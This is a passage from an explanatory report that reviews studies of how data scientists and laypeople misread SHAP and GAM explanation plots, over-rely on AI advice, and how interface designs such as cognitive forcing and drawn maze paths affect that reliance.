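Our graduate's SHAP value of 25 points for age is easy to misread as what being 45 adds to anyone's prediction. For a 45-year-old without a degree, the value is only 15. If our graduate were 25, the prediction would fall by 60 points, from 80% to 20%, but the SHAP value for age would fall by only 50. The SHAP value for the degree would fall by the other ten, although the degree had not changed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes similar misreadings of a medical model and notes that they disappear when the model is additive, because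 the change in a feature's SHAP value then exactly matches the change in the prediction.

"Not knowing" someone's education can also mean several things. The software might average over everyone in the data, average over people who resemble this person, or fill in a fixed reference value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such versions, which can rank the same inputs differently. Readers may not be able to tell which version produced a plot labelled "SHAP value".

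### Six problems in a census dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use these tools to find faults. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems that come up in their work. They then recruited 11 people through the company's mailing list and gave each a dataset, a trained model, a tutorial and one of the tools. Six used InterpretML's GAM, and five used SHAP with a model made of many decision trees.

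The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers worked each of the six problems into the data or the questions:

| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
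| Duplicate categories | Three different labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours cut into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model using 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average (2.6 if calculated from the counts in the table). The marking was generous and counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing a problem. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

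The figure of 2.5 overstates how much participants noticed, because the two problems that most of them noticed were not faults in the data, and the questions strongly hinted at both. Participants noticed the four faults that the researchers had planted in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one each.

The age fault shows how such errors get into a model. Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average. Suppose the average age in a dataset is 38, and 80 of the 250 people who are that age are high earners. If another 240 high earners have no recorded age and are entered as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 32% to 65%. A model trained on this data learns the false pattern, and its age plot shows a spike at 38.

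One participant using a GAM saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP plot about age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test could not have exposed the fault, because the fault was in the data and the model had learned it, so the test and the plot both reflected it.

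This mistake differs from accepting a wrong diagnosis. The plots showed the models accurately, but the participants treated a pattern in the model as a fact about income.

The same fault occurs in real medical data. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. One input was the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. Clinicians had not measured it in 60% of patients, mostly because their lungs seemed fine, and the dataset used the average, 323.6, for the missing values. The model's risk curve therefore drops sharply at about 323. A patient whose ratio really is 323 has damaged lungs, but the model would rate that patient as low-risk.

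Chen and colleagues write that one can "easily identify" this kind of fault from a GAM's curves, but seven of the 11 participants in Kaur's study did not identify it. Rich Caruana of Microsoft worked on both papers, so the difference may be between people who develop such plots and people who are given them with a tutorial.

Several of Kaur's participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. Two others hardly used them. One, frustrated by a SHAP plot that showed contributions as segments of a bar, asked whether readers were supposed to measure them with calipers. Nobody looked for the faults without a tool, so it would take a controlled experiment to find out whether the plots caused any of the misses.

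### Plots with the names rearranged

Kaur and colleagues then ran an online survey with the same data, models and tools. They kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied answers. Participants could not explore the data themselves, but they saw the results of common checks.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Two groups saw real plots, with 49 people using GAMs and 51 using SHAP. The other two, with 51 people using GAMs and 46 using SHAP, saw plots with feature names rearranged so that the inputs that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most. The rearrangement affected both the overall rankings and the explanations of single predictions, but the models were unchanged.

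Participants described in their own words what the axes meant. Every type of plot had one axis showing a score, such as the SHAP value:

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One input's curve | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

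The top row probably understates what people knew, because a person who wrote only "SHAP value" may have understood more but not made the effort to type a full description. The bottom row is harder to excuse, because about half of the participants gave a wrong description, often saying that the scores were the model's predictions or people's actual incomes.

About two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, and the ratings did not differ significantly between real and rearranged plots. Few people in any group expressed suspicions about the data, the models or the tools.

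Some participants came up with explanations to fit the plots they saw. One person with rearranged SHAP plots thought it made sense that being white, married and college-educated pointed to a high income. Another, with real plots, approved of the model predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they were likely to have inherited assets. Nearly every census variable has some believable link to income, so the rearranged plots may not have looked absurd. More people might have worried if the inputs had been stranger.

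Some participants also based their ratings on the model's accuracy figures, which rearranging the plots did not change. High accuracy is a fair reason to think well of a model, but anyone who believed the rearranged plots should still have asked why the model was using those inputs.

### Signs that people did notice

People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, whichever tool they used, but no less confident in the explanations. So they could partly tell that something was wrong, but their deployment ratings did not reflect this. Gaube's radiologists showed a similar gap between how they rated advice and how they used it. About 100 people saw each kind of plot, so the survey could also have been too small to detect a modest difference in willingness to deploy.

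People who felt more confident that they understood the plots read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and scores on four multiple-choice questions.

GAM users answered those questions more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident in their understanding and found the work less demanding. With rearranged plots, they were also more doubtful about the model. These results favour GAMs, but the two groups saw differently designed charts as well as different models, and a clearer SHAP chart might have narrowed the gap. Three of the researchers, including Caruana, had helped to develop InterpretML.

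People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Even after controlling for experience, people who read the plots more accurately were less willing to deploy it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which tested six kinds of explanation plot on biased models, likewise found that better understanding went with lower trust.

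The correlations between experience and lower confidence were fairly weak, at −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. Some participants also did not fit the pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged plots.

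Data scientists who are cautious about explanations can also misjudge them. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore data on the passengers of the Titanic. The novices built their whole account of the data around the SHAP plots. The experts started from their own hypotheses, looked at the plots selectively and often set them aside. Several blamed SHAP when it had revealed oddities in the data or the model, which was a poor reason to ignore it.

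The novices then answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, and the two groups were about equally confident. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and close reading of the plots helped in answering the questions. The experts' habit of checking the data first might have helped more if the study had included planted faults like those in the census data.

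### How far the results go

Kaur's 11 participants all worked for one company. They had an unfamiliar dataset and little time, whereas a data scientist at work often knows where the data came from and can ask a colleague about an odd value. Nobody was going to use the model, so approving it had no consequences. Both studies by Kaur's team used a table of named inputs, so the results may not apply to models that take images or text as input.

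The survey recruited people outside the company through social media, so the researchers knew less about who took part. Participants rated their own machine-learning experience and received a $20 gift card. When Naqvi and colleagues first recruited volunteers in a similar way, through public forums, they got 400 people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. But most of those they interviewed knew much less than their scores suggested, and some were using AI to answer. People could hardly have used AI that way in 2020, but some of Kaur's respondents may still have been less expert than they claimed.

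Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested SHAP in conditions closer to real work. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases drawn from real financial transactions and public datasets. They always saw the model's risk score, sometimes alone and sometimes with one of the eight versions of SHAP. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but three clearly raised the odds of a higher confidence rating, by 49% to 58%.

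The researchers see this as a serious risk of automation bias. Higher confidence is a warning sign, but it does not by itself mean that analysts followed more wrong scores, and the study did not count switches between right and wrong answers. The effect also varied a lot, and with one version the odds of a higher rating rose by only about 2%.

### Rudin's case for readable models

If people misread explanations of complicated models, one answer is to stop using those models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for models designed to be understandable instead of black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that their owners keep secret.

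Rudin's main objection is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can match a model's outputs while being wrong about how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Their model included race, and they alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race directly. Checking a black box through an explanation also means looking for faults in both the black box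 and the explanation.

Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models are more accurate when the inputs are meaningful, such as age or number of past arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, was no more accurate than three rules based on age and past crimes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's policy that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is about as accurate.

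Kaur's study supports Rudin's point about accuracy, at least for one dataset, where the GAM scored 0.907 on new data and the tree-based model 0.904. A wider comparison of five kinds of GAM with six traditional models, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. The better performance of GAM users gives Rudin some further support, subject to the reservations above about chart design.

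But the study did not test Rudin's main objection. SHAP values add up exactly to the prediction they explain, so the participants' difficulty did not come from a wrong total. Most of them could not say what the SHAP values or the GAM scores meant. The participant who accepted the spike at age 38 was looking at a GAM, where the curve is the model, so even a completely faithful plot did not help.

Different methods of fitting a GAM to the same data can also produce contradictory curves that predict equally well, so a curve that accurately shows how the model uses age may still mislead someone who wants to know how age affects income. The proposal also helps little with tasks that no readable model can do, such as answering the questions about diagnoses that doctors put to language models.

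Kaur and colleagues conclude instead that tools should push users to think more slowly about what they see. Readable models also make it possible to rely less on users noticing problems. Because a GAM's curves are the model, software can search them for faults. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that measures how sharply each curve bends at every point, picks out the most extreme 5% of points and checks whether any fall at an input's average value. In the intensive care data, it flagged four of 13 inputs, including heart rate, whose curve had a small spike that the researchers had missed by eye. The program would probably catch the spike at 38 too, but not the three labels for federal employees, which ten of Kaur's 11 participants overlooked.

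## A controlled test of interpretability tools with practitioners

The 2020 census study had no group working without an interpretability tool, so it could not show whether the tools caused any of the mistakes. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners that included such a group. The people without a tool understood the model better than those with one.

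### Settling for a plausible answer

The researchers expected interpretability tools to encourage satisficing, or choosing an option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, in which people cannot weigh every option because their time, information and mental capacity are limited. Someone ordering from a food delivery app, for example, may pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu.

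Kaur and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and a data scientist with a set of SHAP plots has to say which change would flip the prediction:

- increasing the passenger's family from three people to five
- cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10
- raising the passenger's age from 37 to 70

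Each change could plausibly flip the prediction. A larger family is harder to gather at the lifeboats, a cheap ticket suggests a cabin on a lower deck, and older passengers were less likely to survive. The first two changes do flip it, but the third does not, because the passenger was in first class. A data scientist who checks only that survival falls with age will therefore choose the wrong answer, although the same shortcut happens to give the right answer for fare. Entering the new values into the model would show which changes flip the prediction, but that takes more effort than looking at a plot.

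### Five ways of working

The experiment itself used the 1994 census data again, with two of the faults from the 2020 study (the false ages of 38 and the duplicated education feature). Participants had practised machine learning for 40 months on average. They worked in an online notebook under one of five conditions:

- 25 had a model and no ready-made explanations.
- 24 had a GAM and its plots.
- 25 had SHAP plots.
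- 22 had Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, and 23 had Google's What-If Tool. Both are interactive, so users can filter the data or change a person's details and see the new prediction.

Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove from the model and why it had misclassified someone.

| | No tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Microsoft dashboard | Google dashboard |
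|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |

The group without a tool was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The paper's headline figure of "17% less accurate" refers to a difference of about 17 percentage points. Participants got roughly three out of five answers right without a tool and two out of five with one.

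Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that the dashboards would make people slow down and think. Dashboard users found the work harder than people with static plots did, and one called Google's tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". They also opened more hints, but they spent no more time on the questions and did no better.

### Close to guessing

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone who guessed every time would score 40% on average. The four groups with tools scored 42% between them. If we assume that participants either knew an answer or guessed blindly, we can estimate how many answers they knew:

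share known = (score − 40) ÷ (100 − 40)

This gives 32% for the group without a tool and 4% for the groups with one. The assumption is crude, since a tempting wrong answer can make people do worse than guessing, but if it holds, the tools did more harm than one would infer from the 17 points.

The wrong options were meant to detect satisficing. In one question, participants saw how each feature had contributed to a person's score and had to work out the model's prediction. The right answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong option was that the model predicted a low income because the intercept (the starting point of the score) was strongly negative, which stood out in the chart. Another was that it predicted a low income because the person had never married, which fitted a common belief. A third was plainly wrong.

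The published counts show which kinds of answer people chose:

| Answer | No tool | Any tool | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 42% | 40% |
| Wrong but plausible | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| Plainly wrong | 6% | 15% | 20% |

Satisficing does not seem to explain all of the extra mistakes. It should have produced mostly plausible ones, but plausible mistakes rose by about seven points and plainly wrong answers by more than nine. Kaur and colleagues stress that the share of plausible answers, right or wrong, rose from 39% to 60% among people with tools. However, three of the five options were plausible, so blind guessing would also produce 60%.

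The results therefore fit inattention or confusion about as well as satisficing. The researchers recruited participants through social media, messaging groups and mailing lists and paid them with a $25 gift card. Someone who mainly wanted the card could click through the questions in four minutes if the plots were already there. In the group without a tool, such a person may have given up, leaving more diligent participants in that group. The researchers added help to that condition because they feared people would drop out, but they do not report how many left each group. The groups ended up similar in size, which slightly eases this concern.

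### Did less time cause the lower scores?

Kaur and colleagues attribute the lower scores to satisficing and cite the shorter time as one sign of it. However, they do not report whether slower participants within each group scored higher than faster ones. Part of the time difference was also unavoidable, because people without a tool had to find functions and write code to produce charts that the others already had. Their longer times therefore do not necessarily mean that they spent longer thinking about the charts. Times in the group without a tool also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes around an average of 20.

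Future experiments could test which of these reasons is right. If people with SHAP plots had to spend 20 minutes on the questions and their scores rose, haste was probably the problem. If their scores rose only when they had to make the plots themselves, the benefit would probably come from working with the data.

The group without a tool could still get explanations through its hints, which included code for ranking the features and a link to software that explains single predictions. For the question about the person's income, the hint contained the same kind of chart that the other groups saw automatically. So the experiment compared ready-made explanations with ones that people had to request or build. The extra hints alone cannot explain the higher scores, because dashboard users opened just as many and did worst.

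The questions covered common uses of interpretability tools, so they did not obviously favour people who analysed the data directly. However, the wrong answers put tool users at a disadvantage, because an option based on what stands out in a chart is most tempting to someone looking at that chart. Real charts can mislead in the same way, but probably not on every question a data scientist asks. These tempting options seem to explain less than half of the gap, given how many of the extra mistakes were plainly wrong answers.

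### Confidence, usability and experience

People who answered more accurately were less confident in their answers, with a correlation of −0.25. They were also more likely to suspect errors in the data and less willing to use the model in practice. Kaur and colleagues suggest that tools might work better by encouraging some doubt, even if that makes them harder to use.

These correlations combine all five groups. The group without a tool was the most accurate and also more cautious, which could produce a negative correlation even if less confident participants did no better than confident ones within each group. People who found their setup more usable also reported less effort and opened fewer hints. The researchers interpret this as satisficing, but usable tools are also meant to save effort.

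Experience with machine learning did not make satisficing less likely. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were somewhat less likely to choose the trap based on the chart, but this experience explained only about 9% of the variation in those choices.

### Novices and experts

In the Titanic study by Naqvi and colleagues, the novices, who relied on SHAP plots, scored about seven points higher than the more sceptical experts, a gap of less than one question out of ten. Scores varied so much within each group that the true difference could be anything from about eight points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour.

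The test had no planted faults, so the scores cannot show which group over-relied on SHAP. Trusting a sound plot is appropriate reliance, and it leads to higher scores on a quiz about sound plots.

One novice accepted a prediction because it seemed to agree with a SHAP plot, which the novice remembered as showing that men were more likely to survive. In fact, women were far more likely to survive, as another novice correctly read from a plot. Only two of the experts correctly traced oddities in the plots to the data or the model instead of blaming SHAP.

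The groups were also not clearly separated. The researchers set the threshold for experts at 67% on a test of AI knowledge, but seven of the 11 novices scored above it and one expert scored only 45%. They changed some classifications after interviewing people about their work. That may have been sensible, since test scores had proved unreliable in the first round of recruitment, but it makes the comparison depend on the interviewers' judgement.

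### When explanations disagree

Data scientists can check one explanation against another, but the two may conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described a loan refusal for which two methods disagreed about whether the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal or against it.

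The interviewees mainly cared whether two methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. The researchers turned these concerns into measures, the simplest of which is:

feature agreement = number of features on both top lists ÷ length of each list

Suppose one method's top three features are age, past arrests and sex, and another's are past arrests, age and race. They share two features, so their feature agreement is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position on both lists, so here it is zero.

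Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. Two were KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for slightly altered versions of a case. The other four used gradients, as the simplest saliency maps do. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 10% on the 11 most important words. Agreement was higher for a model of COMPAS scores, but feature agreement is a lenient measure there because the lists contained five of only seven features. Two lists chosen at random would share 71% of their features on average.

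The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a model gives everyone over 40 the same score, a gradient method gives age no importance for a 45-year-old, because a small change in age would not affect the score. SHAP may give age a lot of importance, because people over 40 score differently from the average person. Both are correct answers to different questions, but a data scientist who only wants to know whether age mattered can easily miss the distinction.

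In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When the explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and a method called gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how new it was, 23% were that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data, and 32% were that one explanation better matched their intuition. The reliance on intuition is the most worrying, because an explanation that contradicts a data scientist's expectations may be the one that reveals a fault.

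Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements or no method at all. The figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare data scientists a difficult choice between conflicting explanations, but it would not protect them from faults in the data such as the false ages of 38, which every method could faithfully reproduce.

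### Checking analyses that an AI has written

Many analysts now ask a language model to write the code, run it and report the findings in words. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe the resulting "silent errors", in which the code runs but gives a plausible but wrong answer, for example because the model used the wrong data or definition.

People without technical training often miss such errors even when they are looking for them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight flawed analyses of a television company's sales, with plain-language descriptions of what the AI had done. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Participants caught no flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have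 led to bad decisions. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, although noticing this required knowledge of marketing, not programming.

The researchers then tested two new formats with 18 other participants. The first divided each description into clear steps, and the second also listed alternatives to each step. In one task, the AI had to find the best price within a range but tested only one price. Five of ten people noticed this in the original format, eight of nine with clear steps, and four of nine with steps and alternatives. In four of the eight tasks, though, people found the most flaws when they saw alternatives. The samples were too small to show which format is better. The analyses also came from Llama 3.1, which is now old, and newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving users with subtler ones to find.

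Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested people whose jobs involved data analysis. In one experiment, 90 participants rated ten claims about visits to an online shop, four of which were wrong. One group saw only the claims, one also saw the code and its output, and one saw a panel showing the steps behind each claim. Participants rated accuracy from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate):

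| Claims | No explanation | Code and output | Panel of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims could not tell which were wrong. Seeing the code helped considerably, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at coding or had never coded. Some errors were easy to spot by comparing numbers, such as a claim of "over 2,000 times" when the calculated figure was 1,844.

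The panel's results look even better, but the panel also marked in red each wrong claim and the figure that contradicted it. The experiment therefore shows that people believed accurate warnings, but gives little evidence of whether they could have found the errors from the steps alone. The warnings also missed no errors and raised no false alarms. If a real checker missed an error, users might trust the claim more because the software had approved it, much as radiologists may have been reassured by a mammogram without marks.

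Automated checkers sometimes miss errors. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts sometimes reported that the data supported a hypothesis when the effect pointed the other way, or made the opposite mistake. These errors occurred in fewer than 1% of analyses, but an AI auditor with access to the full record did not catch them consistently. The researchers corrected them with a simple rule that compared each effect's direction with the one the hypothesis predicted.

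Analysts can also check a result by repeating the whole analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running each task many times and using models from at least two providers, after finding that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. If the answers conflict, the analyst knows to look more closely but still has to decide which one to believe, as Krishna's participants did with explanations. The models may also agree because they made the same mistake.

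## Interface designs tested against over-reliance

Researchers have tested several interface designs intended to help users notice mistakes with less work than repeating a whole analysis. Most of these experiments used crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. Researchers have run comparable tests with clinicians or data scientists for only some of the designs.

### Showing how the model works

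Rudin's case for readable models assumes that people who can see how a model works are better able to notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some saw the model's arithmetic, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions nearly always made the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from the display.

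In the first experiment, people who saw the arithmetic of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The model mispriced apartments with odd layouts. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the price. People who saw the model's arithmetic corrected this error less than people who saw a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. The apartment had no true price, but people without a model valued it lower than people who had one.

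In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic overloaded people and made them overlook the layout. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which gave people little to process. A price of $350,000 per bathroom may instead have made the high total look justified, and the warning would have helped under either explanation.

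All these participants were laypeople. The closest evidence from data scientists is weaker but consistent with these results. In the 2020 census study, one participant saw the false spike at age 38 in a GAM's curve and decided that it made sense.

### Putting an explanation beside the advice

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people more willing to accept its advice would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which crowdworkers and the AI were about equally accurate. This left room for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone.

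Researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Those with AI support saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

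On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw words highlighted in support of the answer scored 88%. On all three tasks, people with AI support scored higher than either the AI or people working alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved their scores further.

That average combined opposite effects on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy instead rose by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided, which may have taught them to rely on it less. The results for wrong advice depend on few items, since the AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 LSAT questions.

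The LSAT explanations were also written to persuade. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every option the test-prep book did not defend, using the same tone as the book's argument for the right answer. A language model does something similar when it defends a wrong diagnosis.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they doubted its answer without knowing the right one. Still, among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those given expert-written explanations of this kind called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

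Newer experiments have had similar results. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to advice about people's incomes or risk of reoffending did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), AI advice raised accuracy on visual puzzles from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but adding explanations, heatmaps or predicted probabilities had no detectable further effect.

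Researchers have tested explanations on clinicians more than any other interface design, using feature lists for antidepressant recommendations and heatmaps and boxes on chest X-rays. Those experiments also found little evidence that explanations helped people reject wrong advice.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step to the interface that makes users think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 crowdworkers. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

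Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation listing the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
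| Meals where the AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient it recommended 64% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Despite this reduction, people with no AI did far better on those meals.

The estimates in the last row follow from the other two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. For the forcing designs:

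(57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67

Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have also made people miss some good advice, which is why their total barely changed. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have scored about 63% with forcing and 66% without it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over simply waiting.

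Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues stress that people handled the AI's mistakes best when using the designs they trusted and preferred least. But participants gave their ratings afterwards, and those who had noticed the mistakes had good reason to trust the AI less.

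The researchers also measured Need for Cognition, or how much someone enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing mainly benefited people who scored high on it. The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. When the AI was wrong, high scorers picked the right ingredient 29% of the time, up from 8%, and low scorers 26%, up from 9%, which is nearly the same gain. The groups differed more when the replacement also had to be right. High scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

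Experiments have often required clinicians to decide before seeing a model's advice, but this has not reliably prevented over-reliance. Doctors and students in the earache study still gave up many correct answers, and radiologists in the Milan mammography study followed altered advice about as often whether or not they decided first. Some evidence does support deciding first, as physicians deferred most to a language model when they read its explanation before making up their minds. Requiring an initial decision also takes time, which primary care prescribers interviewed about antidepressant software said they did not have.

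Asking users questions may work better than making them wait. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones once the AI started asking them questions. However, the study compared an earlier phase with a later one, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

### When checking is worth the effort

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Designers can also make it easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. In a simplified form, their account implies that it is worth checking when:

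chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Their own experiments supply most of the figures for an example. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In one version they earned 50 cents for each right answer. Accepting the AI's answer without checking therefore had an expected cost of:

0.2 × 50 = 10 cents

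The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so checking the AI's answer was worth up to 30 seconds. If solving the maze takes a minute, it costs 20 cents of time, and a participant would do better to accept the answer. If the AI draws its path through the maze, and following the path takes 15 seconds, checking costs only 5 cents. Anyone who finds an error still has to solve the maze, but the expected gain after subtracting that cost is 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 6 cents, so checking is worthwhile. In another version a right answer earned one cent, so the expected cost of accepting was 0.2 cents, which does not justify even a second of checking.

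The five experiments, with 731 crowdworkers, mostly fitted this account:

- Drawing the path reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10, where people could easily find the exit themselves, or in mazes of 25 by 25, where the researchers had expected it to help.
- Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) were harder to follow than a drawn path, and did no better than giving no explanation.
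- People over-relied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
- People gave up more pay to have a drawn path than to have written directions.

In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and the colour effectively showed them that the AI was wrong.

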